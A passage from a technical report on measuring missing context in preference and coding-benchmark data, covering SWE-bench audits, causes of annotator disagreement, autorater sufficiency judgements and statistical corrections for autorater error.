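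| Closed-ended | Needs one specific answer | What is the capital of France? | 27.46% |

Incomplete and ambiguous queries together make up at most 20 per cent of the sample. That share is more relevant to training than the 76 per cent figure, which does not measure missing information. Many different summaries of mRNA research could be good, for example, but a competent judge can still tell a good one from a bad one.

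The figure was much higher when the researchers instead asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each query needed further context. All three answered yes for 1,881 queries, or 53 per cent. In the same prompt, the researchers asked the models to write follow-up questions wherever context was missing, which may have made them more likely to find gaps.

These follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers, served as the missing context. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has hypertension. The researchers also had the three models label each question as important or not, and kept only those that all three labelled important, about nine per query.

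People then checked the generated context, but not GPT-4o's category labels. The researchers recruited 251 annotators through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and three of them reviewed the context for each of 154 queries. By majority vote, they considered about 76 per cent of the questions important. They found about 90 per cent of the answer sets realistic, 80 per cent diverse and 75 per cent complete. The annotators therefore rejected about a quarter of the questions that three models had unanimously called important, which suggests that the 53 per cent figure is too high.

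### How context changed the judgements

Malaviya and colleagues then compared three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the judges had the context. In the second, only the judges had it, and in the third, both did. Three people judged each of 100 examples per pair and setting, and five language models judged all 1,881 queries. The table shows the percentage of examples each model won. The rest were ties.

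| Models compared | Judges | No context | Judges have context | Judges and models have context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | Language models | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | Language models | 47.4–47.1 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
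| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | Language models | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

When only the judges had the context, the language-model judges reversed their rankings of all three pairs of models, although one pair had started almost level. The human judges reversed no rankings in that setup, and reversed two when the competing models also had the context. The models then gave different answers, so these two reversals may show which model uses context better rather than what the judges had been missing. The evidence that missing context distorts labels is therefore much stronger for language-model judges than for people.

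Agreement between judges rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points with context. All six increases among the language models were statistically significant, but only one of the six among people was. Agreement here means the share of judges who sided with the majority, so a two-to-one split already counts as 67 per cent. People's agreement was highest, at 77 to 83 per cent, on pairs where one answer satisfied more of the stated requirements than the other.

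Context also changed the reasons judges gave. The researchers collected written justifications and had GPT-4o sort them into those about content and those about surface features such as style, tone and length. The share about surface features was 5 to 7 percentage points lower when the judges had context.

However, the context was invented, and the person who asked about coffee may not have hypertension. The higher agreement shows that judges converge when they share an assumption, not that they have found out what the user wanted.

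Models also make assumptions when a query lacks context. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's default answers would be to different kinds of user. Gemini rated the answers as more relevant to people with basic knowledge of the subject than to experts, and more relevant to Western, middle- or high-income, and young or middle-aged users. People's ratings of 25 queries per attribute correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the finding on income is the least certain.

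Even with the missing attribute added to the prompt, GPT-4o adapted better to some users than to others, especially when they differed in age, gender or the length and detail they wanted in a response. In those cases the model failed to use the added information well.

### Coding tasks with hidden tests

When a program grades code by running tests, the missing information is usually something the tests require but the prompt omits. SWE-bench is a set of coding problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue (a user's bug report or request) and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass the tests that accompanied the real fix, without the model seeing those tests, and must not break anything that worked before.

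For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers with Python experience checked 1,699 of these tasks. They scored each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was, and again on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A score of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. Three developers scored each task and OpenAI kept the highest score, so a 2 or 3 from one developer was enough to exclude it.

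By this rule, 38.3 per cent of tasks had underspecified issue descriptions and 61.1 per cent had unfair tests. OpenAI excluded 68.3 per cent of tasks for these or other major faults. The first two shares add up to 99.4 per cent, about 31 points more than the total excluded, so at least 31 per cent of tasks must have had both faults.

In many of those tasks, both faults probably come from the same missing information. In one task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't read.

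OpenAI acknowledges that keeping the highest of three scores probably excluded too much. The average developer must have objected to between 13 per cent of the issue descriptions (if no two developers ever objected to the same one) and 38 per cent (if all three always agreed).

OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of them, compared with 16 per cent of the original benchmark. Success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so a shift towards easier tasks does not fully explain the improvement.

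In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any fault they found. They judged 59.4 per cent of the tasks to have serious faults:

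- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded particular implementation details. One imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentions.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked behaviour that the description omits. One description covered a single bug, while the tests came from a fix for three.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the audited tasks, which the auditors chose because a strong model often failed them. That is 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If the engineers were right, 16 per cent is the minimum for the whole benchmark, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

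OpenAI also found that some models already had the missing information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue did not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. A prompt can therefore contain enough information for a model trained on the project's history but not for other models.

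OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer coding tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after a further audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

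The agents could run tests and read the surrounding code, so they could tell whether a model could resolve an ambiguity by studying the project or had no reasonable way to infer the requirement. Someone who reads only the prompt can't make that distinction and would probably count too many tasks as underspecified.

The problems fell into four categories: underspecified prompts, misleading prompts, overly strict tests, and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a prompt that asked for one space when the hidden test expected two. That prompt contained the wrong information, so adding context without correcting it would not have helped.

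The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised the benchmark, based on an independent audit of 100 random tasks done with help from Claude. The most common problem was lenient tests. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied an address. The benchmark's creators had tried to fill gaps in the prompts by adding lists of requirements, but these often included details that the tests never checked. A commenter who audited the full set estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

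The audits examined SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which are evaluation sets, and did not examine any training data. The issues and tests in these sets came from projects whose developers had discussed the details among themselves, so a training set built from the same kind of material will have the same gaps unless someone fills them. The audits' percentages can't be applied to training sets, because they depend on which projects a team uses and how it filters the tasks. In an evaluation, a test that demands an unmentioned detail only lowers a model's score, but in reinforcement learning it also rewards the model for guessing or remembering that detail.

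### Why annotators disagree

When several people have labelled the same pair, their disagreement can reveal missing information without a new review of the prompts, but it can also have other causes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, and notes that they interact. For instance, people from different groups may read an ambiguous sentence differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement due to mistakes or unclear guidelines, which a team should fix, from disagreement due to personal beliefs, which it should record and study.

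Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models scored the two answers in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. They also examined why annotators disagreed, using MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of about 12,000. After the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators chose different answers in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 divided pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 more from each to check that they applied the causes consistently, and their agreement was moderate.

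| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Compliance or refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

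A pair could have several causes. "Underspecified task" means the two answers addressed different, valid readings of the prompt. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described the database software in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. If the samples are representative, this cause affects about 8 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 5 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

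Those estimates leave out other kinds of missing information. The right level of complexity depends on what the user already knows, as with the colchicine question, and the right length may depend on why the user is asking. If a team counts these as gaps in the prompt, missing information contributes to a much larger share of the disagreements. The team could instead attribute disagreements about complexity and length to the annotators' personal tastes, which a clearer prompt would not change.

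Measuring disagreement also misses cases where every annotator makes the same wrong assumption, and teams may remove pairs that annotators disagreed on before they release a dataset. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to get the individual labels from its creators.

Automatic judges can also hide disagreement. A language model judge chose a winner in 74 per cent of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73 per cent of those on which they agreed. For HelpSteer2 the figures were 57 and 65 per cent. On a separate set of underspecified prompts, a judge scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked for clarification 6.9. The researchers also inspected the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and found that eight were underspecified.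 On six of these, one of the models asked for clarification, and it lost on five.

### When the same person gives different ratings

Some disagreement comes from annotators who have no settled view. Asking an annotator to rate the same answer to the same prompt twice helps to identify this kind of disagreement, because differences between annotators can't explain a change in the rating.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 closely matched pairs of ratings by the same person in PRISM, the dataset that supplied the question about the South African president. In 136 of these pairs (20 per cent), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. An appendix gives a rate of 55 per cent for a pool of 43,933 pairs, but those pairs appear to be matched by prompt and not necessarily by answer, and different answers can deserve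 different scores.

In 44 of the 136 inconsistent cases, the prompt, the answer and the model that wrote it were identical. The researchers judged that 25 of these were "non-attitudes", or ratings from people with no real preference. For example, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as preferences formed on the spot, such as when someone gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A guideline on when to stay neutral could settle the Kanye West case, but added context would not give someone a strong view about a greeting.

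Ghafouri and colleagues also used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Li, Mire and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, so disagreement should be higher than in ordinary data. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of differently worded prompts that they considered equivalent, and 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

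The pairs were not always equivalent. In one, the first prompt asked how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second came from someone who claimed to be studying penetration testing. One annotator rated them 93 and 12. The prompts differed both in wording and in the information they gave about who was asking and why. Only three equivalent pairs were available, and a single researcher judged which pairs were equivalent.

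The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts, but its detailed results support a smaller figure. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the label of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and using only the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3 per cent). The 18.6 per cent figure is close to the sum of the two, but only the first measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators.

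The test's definition of consistency is also debatable. The test compared the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the spread across random prompts, rather than comparing repeated ratings of one prompt. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt a high rating counts as consistent, while someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within each theme may count as inconsistent. This could help explain why the "consistent" annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

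Recording annotators' traits might not explain much of the variation in PluriHarms ratings. Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3 per cent of the variation, or 6.9 per cent with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts accounted for 27.3 per cent. Most of the variation was between prompts, which limited how much the traits could explain. Safety models still predicted ratings better when the researchers adapted them to individual annotators.

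Many datasets lack the records needed for these checks. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available records usually contain prompts, answers and labels, and often timestamps, but don't reliably identify the annotator. Adding repeats to new data is cheap, however. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling project. Repeats can't reveal consistent differences in how annotators interpret a criterion. For example, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

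### Why the shares are not comparable

The main figures for missing information have different denominators and different standards of proof.

| Source | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malaviya and colleagues | GPT-4o labelled the query incomplete | 18% of 3,580 queries |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Three models all wanted more context | 53% of the same queries |
| OpenAI, 2024 | At least one of three developers found the issue severely underspecified | 38% of 1,699 tasks |
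| OpenAI, February 2026 | Tests checked behaviour that the description omitted | 19% of 138 tasks that o3 often failed |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | The task was broken for any reason | 27% or 34% of 731 tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Researchers traced a disagreement to an underspecified task | 20% or 22% of divided pairs |

Even OpenAI's three audits do not show a trend, because their categories changed. In 2024 the developers judged issue descriptions separately from tests. The February 2026 audit called tests that check unstated requirements "wide tests", and the July audit renamed that category "underspecified prompts". To know whether its data has improved, a team needs to keep the definition, the reviewers and the sampling method the same.

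An audit also can't show how much the missing information harms a trained model. None of these studies compared models trained with and without the flagged examples, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model. The share of examples that lack information is a poor guide to the harm, because a reward model can sometimes infer what is missing, as it did at first with the instructions in HH-RLHF.

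## How to measure the share of examples with enough information

A team that wants to know how much of its own preference data lacks information has to measure it, because published audits use different definitions and cover other people's data. A program can first search every record for missing parts. People and an autorater (a language model that labels examples for a stated property) can then judge a sample of records. Finally, two experiments with reward models can show whether the recorded context affects the models' scores.

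### Mechanical checks

A program can check the whole dataset, so its counts have no sampling error. The program should read the exact text that reaches the reward model, after the training code has applied its formatting and length limit, because those steps can remove information that the stored record contains.

| What may be missing | What the program looks for |
|---|---|
| Text beyond the length limit | More tokens (words or pieces of words) than the limit, counted with the reward model's own tokenizer |
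| System prompt | A system prompt in the original log but not in the training text |
| Earlier turns | Fewer turns than in the log, or a first message that reads like a reply ("yes, the second one") |
| Files and images | Phrases such as "the attached report" in a record with no attachment |
| Tool results | A tool call with no result after it |
| Date | Words such as "today" or "latest" in a record with no timestamp |

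The information lost from a truncated record depends on which end the code cuts. Cutting from the start of a long conversation removes the system prompt first, while cutting from the end can remove the passage where the two answers differ. If that passage is lost, the reward model receives two identical inputs and gives them the same score. The loss is then 0.69 whichever answer the annotator chose, and the model learns nothing from the pair. Some training code discards over-length pairs instead of truncating them, so a team should also compare the number of pairs before and after loading.

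A truncated record may still contain enough information. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sufficient Context* for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents and adds them to a question before a model answers. They cut the documents to 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000 tokens and had an autorater judge whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question. The share of questions with enough information hardly changed between 10,000 and 6,000 tokens, and fell only modestly at 2,000. The number of truncated records is therefore an upper limit on how many lost necessary information to truncation, and someone has to judge a sample of them to estimate the actual number.

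Phrase searches miss any wording that isn't on the list. A user may ask "what's wrong with my essay?" without pasting the essay, and a question about who holds an office may contain no word like "latest". A team can estimate how much the search misses by reading 100 random records that the search did not flag. If none of them is missing information, the share of unflagged records with missing information is probably below 3 per cent.

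### Defining sufficient context

No program can detect that the better answer about colchicine depends on who is asking, so this takes judgement, and the judges need a definition of enough information. Joren and colleagues define it for question answering. A question and its context have sufficient context if and only if some plausible answer to the question exists, given the information in the context. "Plausible" means the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a team can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer.

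Text that is relevant to a question often lacks the information needed to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause a 404 error is closely related but doesn't name a laboratory.

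Joren and colleagues also require the context to resolve any ambiguity in the question and answer the resolved question. For "What sport does Mia play?", a context is sufficient if it says that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball, because it answers the question for either Mia. If the context itself is ambiguous, it has to contain enough information to tell the possibilities apart. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille would establish that it is France.

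### Testing the autorater

To test whether a model could apply the definition, Joren and colleagues built a gold set, which is a small, carefully labelled sample. It had 115 questions with contexts from four standard benchmarks. Human experts labelled them without using the correct answers or any model's responses. The researchers deliberately made the set difficult, for example by adding text that mentioned the person in the question but didn't answer it.

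Their best autorater was Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt. The prompt includes the query's date and an instruction to list the questions the model must answer to reach a verdict, including questions about hidden assumptions. The model then answers them, writes an explanation and outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

The published accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that 62 of the 115 examples were sufficient and 53 were not. (An appendix implies 63 and 52, which makes little difference.) These counts let us calculate each method's sensitivity, the share of sufficient examples it recognised, and its specificity, the share of insufficient examples it recognised.

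| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 93.0% | 58/62 (93.5%) | 49/53 (92.5%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 87.0% | 54/62 (87.1%) | 46/53 (86.8%) |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained as an autorater | 87.8% | 58/62 (93.5%) | 43/53 (81.1%) |
| TRUE-NLI, which tests whether the context implies the known answer | 82.6% | 45/62 (72.6%) | 50/53 (94.3%) |
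| Search for the known answer in the context | 80.9% | 47/62 (75.8%) | 46/53 (86.8%) |

The 93 per cent accuracy was measured on only 115 examples, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 87 to 96 per cent. Including a worked example in the prompt led to seven more correct verdicts. FLAMe correctly identified as many sufficient contexts as the best method but wrongly classified ten insufficient ones as sufficient. Its limited input length may be partly responsible, because the researchers split each context into 1,600-token pieces and counted the whole context as sufficient if FLAMe classified any piece as sufficient. Each extra piece was another chance for a false positive.

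The FLAMe prompt in the paper's appendix also reverses its definitions, defining "sufficient" as documents that are not sufficient. FLAMe's accuracy suggests that this is a printing error or that the researchers allowed for it, but a team should check its own prompt for similar mistakes before labelling thousands of examples.

Joren and colleagues then applied the Gemini autorater to three datasets. FreshQA contains questions about facts that change over time, with web pages that people chose to support the answers. The autorater labelled 77.4 per cent of 452 FreshQA questions sufficient. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, it labelled 55.4 per cent of 500 examples insufficient. In HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, it labelled 44 per cent of the development set sufficient, compared with more than 88 per cent of the training set.

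A strong model can answer an example correctly even when the example lacks enough information, so a correct answer doesn't show that the example is sufficient. Large models answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly when the autorater had judged the context insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess correctly half the time, and others concerned facts the model had learned in training.

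### Adapting the question to preference pairs

A reward model has to learn which of two answers is better, and a record can contain an answer to the user's question without showing that. Suppose one answer to the question about Mia is "basketball" and the other is "volleyball". The context is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't show which Mia the user meant, so it doesn't identify the better answer. Similarly, a full medical reference on colchicine would answer the dosing question without showing whether the technical or the plain version suits the person asking.

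An unanswerable prompt can still produce a useful comparison. If a user asks for a summary of a file that never arrived, no correct summary is possible. But if one answer points out that the file is missing and the other invents its contents, the first is clearly better under any guideline that favours honesty. Deleting every unanswerable prompt would remove the pairs that teach a model to admit when information is missing.

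The unit to judge is therefore the pair, together with the labelling guidelines. One prompt can be sufficient for a pair in which one answer is plainly wrong, and insufficient for a pair of good answers that suit different readers. The judge needs to see both answers but not the annotator's label, which would encourage the judge to look for reasons to agree with it. A workable instruction is:

> Decide which answer an annotator should prefer, using only this record, the guidelines and general knowledge. Do not assume anything about the user that the record does not support. If the choice depends on a missing fact, name it and give two realistic values that would lead to different choices.

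The last sentence guards against overcounting, because a missing fact only matters here if it could change the choice.

*S2G-RAG* (2026) includes a prompt for judging retrieved documents, which requires the judge to list missing items and ignore anything it knows that the documents don't support. A preference judge should likewise ignore facts about the user that the example doesn't support, but it can use general knowledge, because a competent annotator may use medical knowledge or look something up. *MARA* (2026), whose prompt also judges retrieved documents, adds a middle verdict, "partially sufficient", for text that is useful but lacks critical details. For preference pairs, a team needs a different middle verdict, "equally good", for cases where nothing is missing and neither answer is better. The team should report these pairs separately because their labels are close to random even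 though the pairs are complete.

A team should ask twice whether each pair contains enough information, first with everything on the annotator's screen and then with only the reward model's inputs. If 85 per cent of pairs pass the first time and 73 per cent the second, annotators lacked information for 15 per cent of pairs, and the way the team saves its data removed needed information from at least another 12 per cent.

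Prompts for reinforcement learning have no stored answers to compare, so the judge decides whether the policy could use the prompt, and anything the policy can look up or ask, to work out what the grader rewards. A judge of coding tasks therefore needs access to the project's files, as OpenAI's investigator agents had when auditing SWE-Bench Pro.

### Sampling, and how many people should rate each example

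A team should divide the data into strata, or groups of similar records, and sample from each, because an overall figure can hide a group with few sufficient examples. For instance, a mixture of nine parts HotpotQA training set to one part development set would be about 84 per cent sufficient overall, even though fewer than half the development examples are sufficient. Useful criteria for dividing preference data include the source of the prompt, whether the conversation has one turn or several, whether it includes tools or attachments, and whether a mechanical check flagged the record. The team can draw the same number of records from each stratum, report the share that are sufficient in each, and weight those shares by stratum size to get an overall figure.

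People have to label part of the sample as a gold set, and the team has to decide how many people should rate each example. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more examples and more raters per example. The study used a simulator built from real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. It simulated two models, one that matched the human ratings and one with added noise, and looked for the split that needed the fewest ratings to tell them apart reliably.

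The best design depended on the scoring method. For comparing each model's majority answer with the human majority, one or two raters per example worked best in four of five cases, with 250 to 2,500 ratings in total. The exception, a twelve-option question about tweets, needed 100 raters. For comparing the full spread of opinion, 250 to 1,000 ratings in total were enough, but the best designs had 40 to 240 raters per example. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual three to five raters are often too few and capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

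Other studies disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that up to 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results for the same budget. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), more raters were needed when simulations accounted for each rater's habits across items, and the best number for the chatbot safety data rose from 40 to 100.

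All of this research concerns comparisons between models, and Pandita and colleagues have not tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings. Estimating a share is a simpler problem. If *N* examples each get *K* ratings, the variance of the average rating is

*b*/*N* + *w*/(*N* × *K*)

where *b* is the variance between examples and *w* is the variance between raters of the same example. With 300 ratings, one rater per example gives (*b* + *w*)/300, while three raters give (3*b* + *w*)/300. One rater per example is therefore best if the average rating is all the team wants.

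But a gold set is also used to measure the autorater's errors, and for that its labels need to be right. Suppose each of the 115 examples had one rater, who was wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the autorater. Gemini's sensitivity would then appear to be about 86 per cent instead of 94, and its specificity 83 per cent instead of 92. If three raters make independent errors at that rate, their majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Three raters with a written rule for settling splits are a reasonable default for gold examples. If the raters still disagree on many examples after discussion, the guidelines probably need work, and having a larger panel rate a few dozen of those examples would show how opinion divides.

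### Correcting for the autorater's errors

Suppose a team runs its autorater on 2,000 examples and it calls 70 per cent of them sufficient. That figure includes some insufficient examples that the autorater wrongly accepted and leaves out some sufficient ones that it rejected. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If θ is the true share, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity, the autorater will call this share sufficient:

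*p* = *q*₁ × θ + (1 − *q*₀) × (1 − θ)

Solving for the true share gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

With the rates from Joren and colleagues' gold set, the corrected share is (0.700 + 0.925 − 1) / (0.935 + 0.925 − 1), or 72.6 per cent. The correction raises the share because most examples are sufficient, so wrong rejections outnumber wrong acceptances. At these rates, the two errors cancel when the true share is 54 per cent, and below that the raw figure is too high. If the same rates applied to the three question-answering datasets, the corrected shares would be about 81 per cent for FreshQA, 43 per cent for Musique and 42 per cent for the HotpotQA development set.

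The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)²

where *n* is the number of examples with only an autorater label, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of sufficient and insufficient gold examples. In the worked case, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.000105, 0.000099 and 0.000513. The standard error is 3.1 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 66.5 to 78.7 per cent. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted version for small gold sets, which gives 66.8 to 80.3 per cent.

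If the team ignored the autorater's errors, it would report 70 per cent with an interval of 68 to 72 per cent. That interval is a third as wide as the corrected one and excludes the corrected estimate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true share, except at a few values of that share. The corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

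The last two terms come from the gold set and together make up 85 per cent of the variance. More autorater labels can't remove this part of the uncertainty, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. The table gives the margin of error for different designs, assuming the same error rates and the same mix of gold examples.

| Gold examples | Other examples with autorater labels | 95% margin, in percentage points |
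|---|---|---|
| 115 | 2,000 | ±6.1 |
| 115 | 20,000 | ±5.7 |
| 115 | Unlimited | ±5.6 |
| 460 | 2,000 | ±3.7 |
| 460 | 20,000 | ±2.9 |
| 115 random examples | None | ±8.1 |
| 460 random examples | None | ±4.1 |

Ten times as many autorater labels reduce the margin by less than half a point, while four times as many gold examples reduce it by 2.4 points. The last two rows show the margin when people label random examples and report the share without using an autorater. They would need about 205 labels to match the margin of ±6.1 points that 115 labels and an autorater provide.

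With a weaker autorater, human labels alone are better. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate an autorater must be when the gold set is random and autorater labels are unlimited. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 per cent for the autorater to reduce the variance at all. At 93 per cent, it helps when the true share is between about 10 and 90 per cent. None of the seven language models they tested as judges was accurate enough on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another set of answer comparisons. Judging whether a pair has enough information may be as hard as judging the pair, so a team should label a small pilot set before deciding to use an autorater.

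High accuracy isn't enough to qualify an autorater. If 90 per cent of examples are sufficient, an autorater that labels every example sufficient is 90 per cent accurate, but its specificity is zero. The denominator of the correction is then also zero, so the correction can't produce an estimate.

### Why a team needs its own gold set

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the autorater's specificity on a team's own data is 80 per cent and its sensitivity is still 93.5 per cent, the same 70 per cent corresponds to a true share of 68 per cent. If instead its sensitivity is 80 per cent and its specificity is still 92.5 per cent, the true share is 86 per cent. The team could not find out which is right by collecting more autorater labels.

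The rates are likely to differ. Joren and colleagues' gold set covers factual questions with retrieved documents, and they made it unusually difficult. It contains no pairs of answers, labelling guidelines or facts about users. Gemini 1.5 Pro also dates from 2024, and a newer model would have different, probably lower, error rates.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the gold set and the dataset have different shares of sufficient examples, provided that the autorater's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. They contrast it with the difference estimator used in prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine a few human labels with many machine labels. That estimator takes the share of the dataset that the autorater labels sufficient and adds the average difference between labels in the gold set (human minus autorater). In Joren and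 colleagues' set, Gemini made four errors in each direction, so the average difference is zero and the estimate would stay at 70 per cent.

If a team draws its gold set at random from the same data, the difference estimator is also valid and can be more precise. In the worked case, a random gold set of 115 would give a margin of about ±5.1 points with the difference estimator and ±5.8 with the Rogan-Gladen correction. The correction is better when a team reuses one gold set for new batches of data, because it relies only on the autorater's error rates staying stable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. With either method, a team that changes its autorater can run the new one on the existing gold set without paying for more human labels.

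How a team picks gold examples can also bias the result. For instance, choosing only examples that the autorater accepted would make its sensitivity look perfect. A team that needs more insufficient examples should keep labelling randomly chosen examples until it has found enough. The gold examples should also be separate from the 2,000, because the variance formula assumes independent samples. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states this assumption in its derivation.

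Each stratum needs enough gold examples to show whether the autorater's error rates there are similar to those in other strata. An autorater that does well on short chats may do worse on long agent transcripts, and correcting both with pooled error rates would make one stratum look better than it is and the other look worse. If the rates clearly differ, the team should correct each stratum with its own rates, even though this widens the intervals.

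### Removing the context and retraining

A team can also use reward models to test whether the recorded context helps predict the labels. In the first check, it trains two reward models on the same pairs, one with the full input and one with the context removed, and compares their accuracy on held-out pairs. It can remove the whole prompt, leaving only the answers, or just one part, such as the system prompt.

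In the colchicine example, if the annotators are careful and 70 per cent of askers are laypeople, a reward model that receives the asker's profile could predict every label, while one without it would be right at most 70 per cent of the time.

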